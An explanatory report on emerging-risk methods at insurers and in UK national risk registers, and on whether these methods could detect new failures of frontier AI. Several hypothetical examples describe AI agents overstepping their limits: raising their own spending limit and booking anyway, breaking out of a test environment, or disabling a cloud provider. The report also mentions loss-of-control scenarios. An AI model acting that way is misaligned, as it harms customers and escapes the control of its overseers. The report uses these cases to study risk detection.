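# How insurers and governments look for emerging risks, and whether their methods can detect new failures of frontier AI

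## What emerging-risk methods are and how their success can be measured

An emerging risk is a new or changing risk whose likelihood and cost are hard to estimate from past losses. Insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and governments run regular exercises to find these risks before they cause losses. They search news and scientific papers for early signs, survey experts, keep official lists of national dangers, and track indicators that should change early if a feared development is coming. Some of the risks they now look at come from artificial intelligence (AI), where the most valuable warning would be of a kind of failure that has not yet happened. Whether existing methods could give such a warning depends on how they work and on what counts as a correct warning.

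### Terms and where they came from

Insurers' definitions of an emerging risk differ mostly in emphasis. CRO Forum's *ERI Risk Radar 2022 update* (2022), written by a group of chief risk officers at large insurers, covers both new risks that may develop and existing risks that keep evolving, as long as the uncertainty is high and the potential impact substantial. Lloyd's (2015), the London insurance market, has a more practical definition, which covers risks that insurers may not fully understand or may not have allowed for in their policy terms, prices, reserves or capital. *SONAR* (2025), an annual report on emerging risks by the reinsurer Swiss Re, includes extreme heat, fungi that are adapting to higher temperatures, insurance fraud with deepfakes, and lawsuits over plastics. Plastic is an old material, but the evidence connecting it to particular harms is changing and could lead to lawsuits.

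Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of important developments, followed by sorting and ranking. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015) includes matters at the margins of current thinking that challenge past assumptions. *Facing the future* (Könnölä, Salo and colleagues) traces the idea to the management scholar Igor Ansoff, and the spread of the term to British government departments after 2000. Ansoff's *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) points out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the early 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. A common explanation for earlier corporate surprises had been that the firms lacked such systems.

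Ansoff's proposed remedy was to respond to weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of developments that may or may not become important. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, give the example of an unverified tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face, which could be the first sign of an epidemic. The concept is loosely defined. Könnölä and colleagues quote the futures researcher Tuomo Kuosa's complaint that a weak signal seems to be "everything and anything that is related to substantial potential change".

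Signposts originated separately, in military intelligence, where Cold War analysts kept lists of indicators, such as unusual troop movements, that would suggest an attack was near. A signpost is an observable measure chosen in advance because a change in it would show that a feared development is nearer. The trigger is the value at which a specified action is due. For AI, the signpost might be the length of the longest task that a system can finish alone, and the trigger might be the length at which its developer must tighten security.

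Insurers began to organise this work in the 2000s. Davidson's *Insurers ramp up emerging risk management* cites earlier losses from asbestos and smoking, which were enormous and built up over many years, and from the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came with little apparent notice. The idea for the CRO Forum came up at a meeting in Greece in October 2003, according to Mueller's *CRO Forum* (2015), and its Emerging Risk Initiative published papers on climate change in 2006 and on terrorism and pandemics in 2007. *Emerging risks special interests group*, from Lloyd's, describes a body that dates from May 2007 and connects the market's insurers with Lloyd's own emerging-risks team. Swiss Re has published its *SONAR* reports since 2013.

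A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks, usually scored by likelihood and impact. The British government published its first, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2008), to help people and businesses prepare. RUSI's *The National Risk Register's Value to Business and Communities* explains that the register was based on a confidential assessment of some 80 to 90 types of emergency, which officials had updated every year since 2005. The newest edition of the register came out on 14 July 2026.

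### Exploratory and issue-centred scanning

A horizon scanner can look for unnamed issues or follow ones that have already been named. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues (2012) tried both approaches in a European project on emerging science and technology, which they describe in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*.

In exploratory scanning, the analyst starts with a policy field but no particular issue. The analyst first writes a loose search profile, which pairs the name of the field with words such as "breakthroughs", "tensions" or "crisis", and then collects signals from papers, blogs, conferences and social media. Experts keep the signals that point to something plausible, potentially important and new to policy, and the team groups these into candidate issues.

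In issue-centred scanning, the analyst first looks for a "primary signal", typically an article that describes how some development could lead step by step to a large effect on society. The analyst then searches for "secondary signals", which are things that should become visible if that story is coming true, and keeps tracking them to see whether the issue grows or fades. Secondary signals are similar to signposts. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating a hypothesis and issue-centred scanning to evaluating one, and they regard the two as complementary.

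Scanners can't track a new kind of failure until someone has described it, so the first warning has to come from exploratory scanning or from a source outside scanning. Exploratory scanning is less dependable than tracking known issues. Amanatidou and colleagues call the novelty, quality and reliability of the results of a wholly unfocused search "highly questionable". Wintle and colleagues found in their own exercises that experts who are supposed to pick novel issues drift towards well-known ones. They suggest asking each participant whether they have heard of an issue, so that the organisers can remove familiar ones. Automated searches don't remove the difficulty, since most of them need the right keywords, and choosing keywords takes some idea of what to look for.

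Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps and tools with little human involvement. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays. A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong, described by its mechanism and not only by its harm. "The agent found no fare under the customer's limit, so it raised the limit and booked anyway" describes a failure mode, while "the customer lost money" describes only the harm.

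### Scoring a warning

Some practitioners would object to scoring a horizon scan at all. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge class scanning as foresight, which explores the range of possible futures, rather than forecasting, which predicts. On that view, a scan has not failed merely because an issue on its list never arrives. This is a reasonable defence against complaints about false alarms, but it works less well for misses. Wintle and colleagues describe the aim of scanning as minimising surprises, so an organisation that scans every year and is still surprised can fairly ask why.

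Weather forecasters have argued since the 1880s about how to score yes-or-no warnings, and their scheme also applies to emerging-risk methods. EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a training page for meteorologists, sorts cases into four categories. A warning followed by the event is a correct alarm, and a warning with no event is a false alarm. An event without a warning is a miss, and a case with neither is a correct silence.

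In a hypothetical example, a panel considers 200 possible developments, flags 20 as serious emerging risks, and looks back ten years later.

| | Happened | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 correct alarms | 14 false alarms | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 misses | 176 correct silences | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the method flagged before they happened, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-events that the method did not flag, here 176 out of 190, or about 93%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that later happened, here 6 out of 20, or 30%.

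The panel could truthfully report a "hit rate" of 60% or 30%, depending on which meaning of the term it used. Forecasters often use it for sensitivity, also called probability of detection; *Appendix C Verification Measures*, in the manual for the forecast-checking program MET, treats the terms as equivalent. In everyday speech, a talent scout's hit rate is the share of the scout's picks who turned out well, which is positive predictive value. The Climate Prediction Center's *Hazards Assessment Verification for Severe Storms* (2008), a US government page, uses "hit rate" in a third sense, for the share of all cases that the forecasters got right, including those where they forecast no storm. By that measure they scored 72%, although they had forecast only 14% of the severe storms that occurred and only 31% of their storm forecasts came true.

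The third usage is the most misleading for rare events, because cases where nothing was flagged and nothing happened far outnumber all others. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* describes the classic case, John Finley's tornado forecasts, published in 1884. Finley reported that 96.6% were correct, but critics soon noticed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Similarly, the invented panel was right in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, but a panel that never flagged anything would have been right in 95%.

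Rarity also lowers positive predictive value. If the same panel assesses 2,000 candidate developments, of which 10 still happen, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it again catches 6 events but now raises about 147 false alarms. Only about 4% of its warnings come true, although it is just as good at telling real dangers from empty ones. A low share of fulfilled warnings is therefore weak evidence of a bad method when the events are very rare.

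Some false alarms are worth accepting. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of fog at airports, where forecasters may be justified in deliberately warning too often because a missed event has very serious consequences. The same might well apply to a new failure in a widely used AI system, at least while the response to a warning is modest, such as another test before release. Warning too often would be harder to justify if each warning led to a halt in sales.

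Real exercises rarely permit the full calculation. Counting the cases where a method was right not to warn requires defining the possible warnings first. *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future* (Glahn, 2005) makes this point about tornado warnings, where the number of possible "no" cases is large until someone defines a condition that limits it. The problem is worse for horizon scans, where specificity has no definite value because no list exists of all the developments that participants could have raised. Misses can be counted in principle, but Wintle and colleagues write that assessments of scans are rare and that research has yet to consider the issues that scans missed. Positive predictive value is the easiest of the three to obtain, since it needs only the published list and enough time to see which items came true, but it doesn't measure whether the method would have caught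 a failure that nobody on the panel thought of.

Unlike a tornado forecast, a warning about an emerging risk may also lead a government to prevent the event, which makes the warning harder to score. A scorer who later finds a warning but no event will count it as a false alarm unless somebody has documented what the government did.

The table does not include lead time, the time between a usable warning and the event. A correct alarm six years ahead counts the same as one the evening before, though only the first leaves time to write a regulation or redesign a product. A warning is usable once it is precise enough for someone to act on. If a panel mentions a vague worry in 2020, makes it that precise in 2025, and the event comes in 2026, the lead time is one year.

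### Category, mechanism and event

Every number in the table depends on a judgement about whether the flagged risk occurred, and that judgement depends on how precise the warning was. A prediction can be right about a category ("AI risk"), a mechanism ("agents act beyond their instructions"), or a specific event, including who, where and roughly when ("this travel company's booking agent will overspend on customers' cards this summer").

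The level of detail at which flags are judged can greatly change a score. Suppose that each of the panel's 20 flags named a mechanism, but only two of the six correct alarms named the right one. If only those two count as correct, sensitivity falls from 60% to 20% and positive predictive value from 30% to 10%, though the flags and the events are the same. A flag as broad as "AI may cause serious harm" is almost sure to come true eventually, so its author deserves little credit when it does. Wintle and colleagues advise organisers to decide early whether they want broad issues, such as "increase in hydropower", or specific ones, such as the way dams break up rivers in the Andean Amazon.

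A warning about a category of risk can still be useful if many causes share the same consequences. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", as having a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. Nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, but an employer can plan for long staff absences and a hospital for several years of extra demand. The same reasoning applies to part of the AI problem. A city prepared for a long failure of its payment systems can cope whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused it.

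Preventing a harm usually requires knowing how it comes about. The Australian government uses an online scanning system, the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, to watch for animal and plant diseases. Wintle and colleagues recount how it picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm, which had earlier bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Further intelligence showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia already knew that the virus was dangerous, but that alone did not tell officials what to do at the border. Once they knew the route, they required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. Similarly, "AI risk" is too broad to tell an AI developer what to test, but an engineer could write a test in an afternoon for whether agents raise their own spending limits.

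A more detailed warning isn't always more useful. A company warned that its agent will fail next week can switch the agent off. But without an explanation of the failure, an insurer with a thousand other clients can't tell which of them have the same weakness. Warnings about specific events also tend to come late, when much of the detail is visible but little time remains to act.

Officials who assess risks have their own reasons to favour the broader levels. An account of the British method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists two problems that can hinder an assessment: a description of the risk "so specific" that officials cannot complete parts of the assessment, and a lack of evidence. A new failure mode that is described by its mechanism before anyone has seen it is likely to have both problems.

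An exchange in the British Parliament shows the gap between naming a category of risk and describing a particular failure. In February 2026 a member asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does damage gradually over years. The register separately treats acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. An emergency planner can learn from the chronic-risk category that AI deserves attention, but not which systems an AI agent should be kept away from or who would have to shut it down.

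## How insurers and reinsurers look for emerging risks

Insurers scan for developments that could make them pay claims they did not expect. In slides about its early-warning system, Swiss Re (2019) traces the work to a question its chief risk officer asked in 2000: "What will be the next asbestos?" Manufacturers had put asbestos into ships, factories and homes for decades before sick workers began to win lawsuits against them, and Swiss Re puts the losses so far at $100 billion. The company lists other expensive developments it missed, including tobacco, the collapse of dams holding mining waste, and the financial crisis. In its view, many such losses had little to do with pricing. An insurer that has undercharged for a known risk can raise its price next year, but it can't withdraw the cover it sold over the previous thirty years.

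### Insured loss, accumulation and silent exposure

An insurer pays only when a harm matches the terms of a policy. If a warehouse burns down, its owner can claim on a property policy for the building and perhaps for lost income. Liability insurance also requires someone to hold the policyholder legally responsible for an injury. Staff who assess an emerging risk therefore have to work out who would claim and under which kind of policy.

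They also look for accumulation, where one cause produces claims under many policies. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from a computer failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and in more than 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between 4 and 17. Now suppose all the clients use the same cloud provider, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and causing every client that loss. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer typically pays nothing for decades and then $1 billion at once. A $50 million reserve would easily cover a year of independent failures, but only 5% of the loss from a shared one.

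Swiss Re's experts named cloud accumulation among the largest short-term challenges in their 2017 report, according to Insurance Journal (2017). The CRO Forum's *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2022) includes the same concern and the possibility that attackers could hit many industrial plants at once. Frontier AI may create a similar problem, because many businesses use the same few models, and a failure mode in one model could affect all the businesses that use it at the same time.

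Silent exposure is loss covered by a policy that never mentions the cause. Many property policies cover "all risks", which means any physical loss or damage that the wording doesn't exclude. Insurers who wrote these policies with fires and storms in mind often neither included nor excluded cyber attacks. Swiss Re (2013) warned in its first public SONAR report that cyber attacks could trigger business-interruption cover, which pays for the income a company loses while it can't operate. It also warned that losses from several coordinated attacks could add up to more than insurers expected.

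In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to company networks around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under all-risks property policies. Several of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the malware. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the insurers still in the dispute settled in early 2024.

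Four years before NotPetya, Swiss Re correctly identified a type of cover that such an attack would trigger. It was less accurate about the mechanism, since its example was an attack on systems that control power, water or transport, whereas NotPetya wiped ordinary company computers. Silent cover also remained on the market after the warning. In January 2020, more than six years after Swiss Re's report, Lloyd's began to require its insurers to state whether property policies covered cyber losses.

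Old liability policies can carry silent exposure that emerges more slowly. The CRO Forum discusses endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones and occur in some plastics, cosmetics and pesticides. If courts accept that these chemicals harmed people, the claims may fall on policies that insurers wrote before scientists had established the link. Asbestos claims reached insurers in much the same way.

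### How SONAR works

SONAR stands for "systematic observation of notions associated with risk". A notion is roughly what other scanners call a weak signal. Swiss Re collects notions from its underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, and from client managers, risk experts and other staff. *Making Risk Management Adaptive to a Faster, Taller, Bigger World* (Tanner, 2015) also lists claims managers, outside scientists, industry bodies and futurists. Tanner was a senior risk manager on the Swiss Re team that runs SONAR.

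Swiss Re's *Emerging risks*, a web page from the time of the 2020 edition, describes how the company looks for these risks. Employees post notions on an internal website, where colleagues can discuss them. Specialists periodically group related notions and assess how they could affect the business. They also gather early signals from research institutions and use digital scanning tools. Finally, they investigate selected topics in depth.

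For example, an underwriter might post that a travel company's AI agent had raised its own spending limit. A colleague in another country might add a similar case from a bank. A specialist could then group the two notes under "agents that exceed their authority" and ask whether the customers' losses would fall under the companies' liability policies, their cyber policies or neither. SONAR could pick up a new failure mode this way, but only after a client had noticed it and mentioned it to someone at an insurer. If the failure had appeared only in a developer's private tests, Swiss Re's staff would have to learn of it from outside.

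Commercial considerations matter more as a notion moves through the process. Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework* explains that nobody can know in advance which signals will become emerging risks, so the company scans broadly and then concentrates on the signals with the greatest potential impact on insurance. Swiss Re accepts that many notions will come to nothing.

According to Swiss Re's slides, the specialists assess a notion by combining it with lessons from past claims to build a scenario of future ones. For example, when the 2013 report covered nanotechnology, studies had found harmful effects from some nanomaterials, and there was some evidence that certain nanostructures build up in organs. Swiss Re compared this with asbestos and concluded that large losses were possible under product liability, workers' compensation and environmental policies. Such an analogy is more helpful for a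 new harm that follows the same legal route as an old one than for a failure with no precedent, which is the kind an AI developer would most want to know about.

Patrick Raaflaub, then Swiss Re's chief risk officer, told Insurance Day that modelling emerging risks is "almost impossible" until insurers have better understanding and reliable data. Swiss Re instead rates them by potential impact and by how soon they may mature. In 2013 it used three levels of impact, covering financial, regulatory and reputational consequences, and three time frames: one to three years, four to ten, and more than ten. It then assigned each topic to the business area most exposed to it. Swiss Re (2025) now scores impact from 0 to 4 in each of six areas, including property, life and health, and the insurer's own operations.

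These ratings don't include a probability, so a reader can learn that Swiss Re thinks a risk would be costly and might mature soon, but not whether it considers the chance 5% or 50%. Swiss Re pointed out in 2013 that the time frames are not deadlines for action. A risk that may take more than ten years to appear, such as illness from electromagnetic fields, can matter to an insurer now because a liability policy sold today may have to pay for it.

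The annual report contains only a few of the topics. The 2013 edition had 27, the 2018 edition had 18 and the 2025 edition has eight. Swiss Re chose these eight for their novelty, dynamics or urgency after vetting them internally and consulting scientists, clients and other insurers. Extreme heat, fungi and plastics received longer analyses.

| Emerging risk in the 2025 edition | Time horizon | Overall impact | Example of a claim or cost |
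|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | Short-term | High | Workplace accidents caused by heat stress |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Short-term | High | Fraud against insurers |
| Fungi adapting to warmth | Short-term | Medium | Mould in buildings |
| New healthcare technologies | Short-term | Medium | Liability for failures in robot-assisted surgery |
| New uses of drones | Short-term | Low | Lawsuits over invasion of privacy |
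| Plastics | Medium-term | Medium | Lawsuits over health effects |
| Workforce and skill shortages | Medium-term | Medium | Accidents in hazardous industries |
| Ultra-processed foods | Medium-term | Low | Lawsuits against food manufacturers |

The same edition lists five structural risks, which already affect insurers: declining consumer trust, deaths above the expected level, digital technology, ageing populations, and "social inflation", a rise in the cost of claims beyond what economic factors explain. In June 2026, a year after publication, Swiss Re's website still showed this edition as the newest.

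A risk's absence from these lists, such as that of pandemics from the 2025 list, does not by itself show that Swiss Re failed to foresee it. Swiss Re repeats an earlier topic only if it has changed significantly, and in 2013 it left out climate change and gene technology because insurers were already working on them. It also warns that its published themes don't cover the whole range of emerging risks, even its own. To calculate SONAR's sensitivity, a researcher would need all the notions that employees posted internally, including those that the specialists discarded.

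### How Swiss Re handled drug resistance

Swiss Re's slides follow one topic, antimicrobial resistance, from a notion to routine monitoring. Bacteria and other microbes become resistant when they evolve to survive the usual medicines. An entry about this appeared in SONAR in 2010, and the specialists included it in their internal report the next year. From 2012 to 2017, antimicrobial resistance was on Swiss Re's group-wide map of emerging risks.

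In the first published report, in 2013, Swiss Re rated drug resistance as a medium-impact risk that might appear within four to ten years. It followed with an article on antibiotics in 2015 and another on their overuse in farm animals in 2017.

Meanwhile, researchers in the life and health business tried to estimate the cost. They added antibiotic resistance to Swiss Re's model of pandemic influenza, with some scenarios in which 20–40% of infections were resistant and another in which all were. Bacterial infections kill many people whom influenza has weakened, so a loss of working antibiotics would increase life insurance claims. The researchers also used an analysis tool on the company's existing policies. By 2018 the life and health business had taken over reporting and regular monitoring. A different part of the company still had an open question about malpractice policies, which would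 be another silent exposure if they had to pay when patients with untreatable infections sued their doctors.

This case was fairly successful, since a short note led to modelling and then to a team with continuing responsibility. Swiss Re worked out how a danger that doctors already knew about could affect an insurer's accounts, so the case is not evidence that SONAR discovered the danger. The World Health Organization (WHO) had published a global strategy against resistance in 2001. Swiss Re's slides date the WHO's first look at resistance to April 2014, which would put the insurer four years ahead, but that is when the WHO published its first global report on how far resistance had spread.

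### A shared radar, prescribed disasters and scientific papers

The CRO Forum pools judgement across companies. Tanner put its membership at 25 insurers and reinsurers in 2015. The Forum's 2022 radar has 32 risks. A working group of experts from the member companies chose them, rated their impact as small, medium or high, and estimated when they would first affect insurers. The *Emerging Risks Initiative* page from PwC Plus (2024) lists a newer radar with a horizon of one to ten years.

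The radar's nearest time band contains risks that have already had significant effects on insurers. In the 2019 edition, this band meant that effects were already visible in insurance claims, according to SCOR's *2019 Risk Radar, a CRO Forum Publication* (2019). Counting these entries as correct warnings would credit the experts with predicting effects that had already occurred.

The categories also change between editions. Allianz Commercial's *Emerging Risks Initiative* (2022) lists that year's revisions. The working group merged nanotechnology, plastics and toxic chemicals into "Small Particles and Hazardous Chemicals", and merged pandemics with the shifting range of pathogens into "Emerging Infectious Diseases". It replaced "Obesity" with "Metabolic Syndrome". These changes may make the radar easier to use, but anyone scoring it over ten years would have to trace each original risk through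 its mergers and name changes.

Swiss Re drew partly on the CRO Forum's radar for its 2013 SONAR report, so a risk could be on both lists because of a single judgement. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists. Other organisations rely on surveys, including the North American CRO Council for its *Emerging Risk CRO Survey* (2025) and the insurers Allianz and AXA for their annual rankings.

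Lloyd's starts with hypothetical disasters instead of looking for signals. It writes a set of events, called Realistic Disaster Scenarios, and requires the insurers in its market to calculate what each would cost them. The events include hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in California and Japan, and Lloyd's specifies where each one happens and how severe it is. The insurers work out which of their policies would pay, add up the claims, and subtract what they could recover from their reinsurers. Lloyd's can then see how much the whole market could lose.

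This measures accumulation directly. It can also expose silent cover if the insurers check every policy that might pay, not just those labelled with the name of the hazard. However, somebody has to imagine the disaster first. Lloyd's has tried to extend the method to less familiar events, for instance in *Business Blackout* (2015), produced with researchers at the University of Cambridge. In that scenario, attackers use malware to damage 50 generators that supply the north-eastern United States, and insurers pay between about $21 billion and $71 billion.

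Much of the loss in such a scenario depends on how long the power is off, whatever the cause. Insurers could likewise use a scenario in which an AI agent disabled a large cloud provider to test whether they would survive the losses, but not to find out how likely an agent was to do this or how it would do it.

Praedicat, a Californian analytics company, uses scientific papers to anticipate liability claims. Its software finds studies of whether a given substance causes a given disease, assesses how strongly each study supports or contradicts the link, and tracks how the balance of evidence changes as more studies appear. Praedicat uses this to estimate whether scientists are likely to eventually agree that the substance is harmful. It then identifies the industries and companies that make or use the substance, so that an insurer can see which of its clients might be sued and how the losses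 could accumulate.

The method suits hazards like asbestos, where the science develops long before most claims. British doctors described a death from asbestos disease in 1924, but American workers did not begin to win major lawsuits against manufacturers until the 1970s. An insurer that had systematically followed the research could have had decades of warning, but only because scientists had studied asbestos.

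A new AI failure mode would probably be harder to find this way. Developers release new models every few months, and an agent might cause a loss before anyone had published a study of the problem. Searching the literature is more promising for failures that researchers first produce in experiments. Even then, the software would need to recognise descriptions of behaviour, which has fewer standard names than chemicals and diseases do.

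### Which risks the filters favour

All these methods favour harms that lead to claims. In the 2025 SONAR report, Swiss Re gives deepfakes and disinformation a high rating, but the chapter on them is about insurance fraud. Fake evidence of a car crash costs an insurer money directly, while a voter misled by a fake video has no insurance claim to make. This focus is reasonable for an insurer, but a government that used the rating would also adopt the insurer's priorities.

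Extreme heat shows how harm can differ from insured losses, even for a risk that insurers take seriously. Swiss Re cites an estimate of about 489,000 heat deaths a year. It notes that the populations most vulnerable to heat often have little life or health insurance, and that deaths among insured people are usually lower. An uninsured person's death may be just as preventable, but it doesn't add to an insurer's losses.

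The filter can also screen out the largest catastrophes, for a different reason. Insurers commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents from ordinary policies because the losses could exceed what they can pay. Policies also have limits, and once an insurer has paid up to them, the victims bear any further losses. Some catastrophes can still pass the filter because they could destroy an insurer's investments or stop its operations. The CRO Forum's radar covers government debt and military conflict, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine it described the use of nuclear weapons as possible. Still, these methods give insurers little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt their industry from one a hundred times worse.

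Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are also easy to overlook. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and an engineer stops it in time, there is usually no insurance claim, even though the incident may be the best available evidence of a new failure mode. An underwriter who read about the incident could still post it on SONAR, but it would not appear in claims data, which insurers have and most outsiders lack.

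Insurers are well placed to spot emerging risks because they see problems across thousands of clients and lose money when they overlook something. But this may not make their lists accurate, since an insurer can prosper by pricing familiar risks well. Swiss Re's 2025 report ends with a list of themes from 2022 to 2024 that the company had rated as high-impact, including quantum computing and thawing permafrost, but doesn't record what became of them. The CRO Forum's 2022 radar likewise lists the Forum's papers since 2006 without assessing how their warnings turned out. Insurers may keep such assessments privately.

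Swiss Re was more candid in its 2019 slides, which list missed developments, but the list is hard to use as a measure of SONAR's performance. It includes the 2011 floods in Thailand, which halted factories that supplied industries around the world, and the 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin in China. Both happened after SONAR had begun collecting notions, but Swiss Re does not explain whether employees had posted anything relevant beforehand. Its 2013 warning about vulnerable supply chains used the Thai floods as an example.

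## How governments build national risk registers

Governments have to plan for harms that insurers can leave out, such as war and the deaths of people without life insurance. Britain's method is unusually easy to follow because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published guidance that officials wrote for internal use. Officials assess each risk for the classified National Security Risk Assessment and then decide how much to include in the public version, most recently the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). For the 2023 register, they grouped some of the most sensitive risks by theme and plotted only the average score of each group.

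### From a department to a scenario

Every risk in the British system has an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on the plan's first year, says this "lead" department must identify serious risks in its field and ensure that plans exist for responding to them. The Cabinet Office coordinates the process. People who know the subject therefore assess the risks, but this also means that departments judge how serious their own problems are. A risk that falls between several departments may have no obvious owner.

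The risk's owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without a common standard, one department might describe a typical flood and another the deadliest imaginable epidemic, and nobody could compare the two. Guidance from about 2016, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives "Flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days" as an example. From these figures, other officials can work out how many people would need shelter.

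The same guidance says a scenario should be specific enough to assess but broad enough to help with general planning. "Terrorism" is too broad, and an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site is too narrow. "An explosive attack on a crowded place" is about right. Officials chose not to divide it into attacks on shopping centres and attacks on streets, because the casualties and damage would be similar.

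Events can turn out worse than a reasonable worst case. For disease X, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the UK government assumes that half the population falls ill, but says the real share could be higher or lower.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those can change faster. The 2026 register has five likelihood bands. The last two columns below convert these bands to a chance per year, assuming the chance is the same every year.

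| Score | Chance within the period | Per year, if non-malicious | Per year, if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |

An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident with the same score, when the two are compared at the edges of the bands.

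Departments also estimate malicious and non-malicious risks differently. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 register, owners of non-malicious risks use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage. An AI agent that broke into a computer system without instructions from anyone would fit neither method well, because officials would have no human attacker whose intent they could assess and few past accidents from which to calculate a rate.

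Officials assess impact across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. Human welfare includes deaths, injuries and evacuations, while behaviour includes public outrage. The assessment focuses on effects within Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The 2023 method scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and combined the results into a single score. The overall scale is logarithmic, so a step from 4 to 5 adds much more harm than a step from 1 to 2.

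### Expert challenge and a place on the matrix

Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then review the assessments. Each panel has an independent chair. The Cabinet Office asks the specialists to correct or add to the information, point out uncertainties and resolve inconsistencies between scores. All of these tasks start from risks that departments have already submitted. Experts have a better opportunity to raise a missing risk earlier, when officials consult them about which risks to include. Under the 2016 guidance, a risk's owner could reject the reviewers' recommendations but had to give a clear reason.

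Finally, officials plot each scenario as a dot on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Lines from each dot show how uncertain the scores are. The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

Risk 38, a failure of the water supply, shows how officials score a risk's likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, from an earlier edition of the register, describes a scenario in which one or more treatment works fail and a region loses key water and wastewater services. Officials class this as an accident, so they estimate its likelihood over five years. They put it at 5–25%, which gives a score of 4. They call this "high", although the bottom of that range is a chance of only about 1% in a given year.

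The impact would depend on how many people lost water and for how long. Schools, hospitals and care homes would struggle to function, and the usual response could fail if hundreds of thousands of customers had no water or the outage lasted for weeks. In 2026 officials raised the impact score to 5, or catastrophic, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Risk 38 is now in the top row of the matrix, one column from the right, alongside disease X. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes these two as the most severe risks facing Britain.

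The government attributes the higher score to better analysis of the consequences, not to a new danger. If officials underestimated the effects of losing something as familiar as tap water, their scores for less familiar risks may be even less reliable.

A risk's place on the matrix can affect how much planning it gets. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also published guidance from before the 2022 assessment, under which officials used the matrix to decide which risks were likely to need a specific plan. Generic plans would cover the common consequences of risks with limited or moderate impact. Officials had to judge which approach to take for severe but unlikely risks.

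### Why chronic risks have a separate assessment

This method works best for events with a beginning and an end. Officials tried to fit chronic risks, such as modern slavery, into it by describing the worst case as an increase over a specified period. They dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023.

The replacement, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025), covers 26 risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, skills shortages and the effects of AI. The government considers probabilistic assessment less effective for such risks because they are systemic and enduring. For example, it makes little sense to estimate the chance that climate change will occur "at least once" in five years. End-to-end encryption is on the list but has no chapter because officials were still reviewing their analysis.

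The team began each assessment by reviewing the literature, and government and academic experts then challenged the review. Next, the team used existing scenarios and workshops to explore how the risk might develop. Finally, it mapped how chronic and acute risks affect one another. State threats had the most direct links, including links to 11 acute risks, such as biological and conventional military attacks on Britain.

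The government also suggests an exercise for businesses and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. It then chooses the most challenging story and works through the consequences over a period that can extend to 20 years or more. The government recommends starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. The exercise leaves much more room for unfamiliar dangers than the register's method, though the stories still start from the 26 listed risks.

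The two documents are meant to be used together. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks contribute to it or make it worse. For example, the owner of a pandemic risk has to consider antimicrobial resistance.

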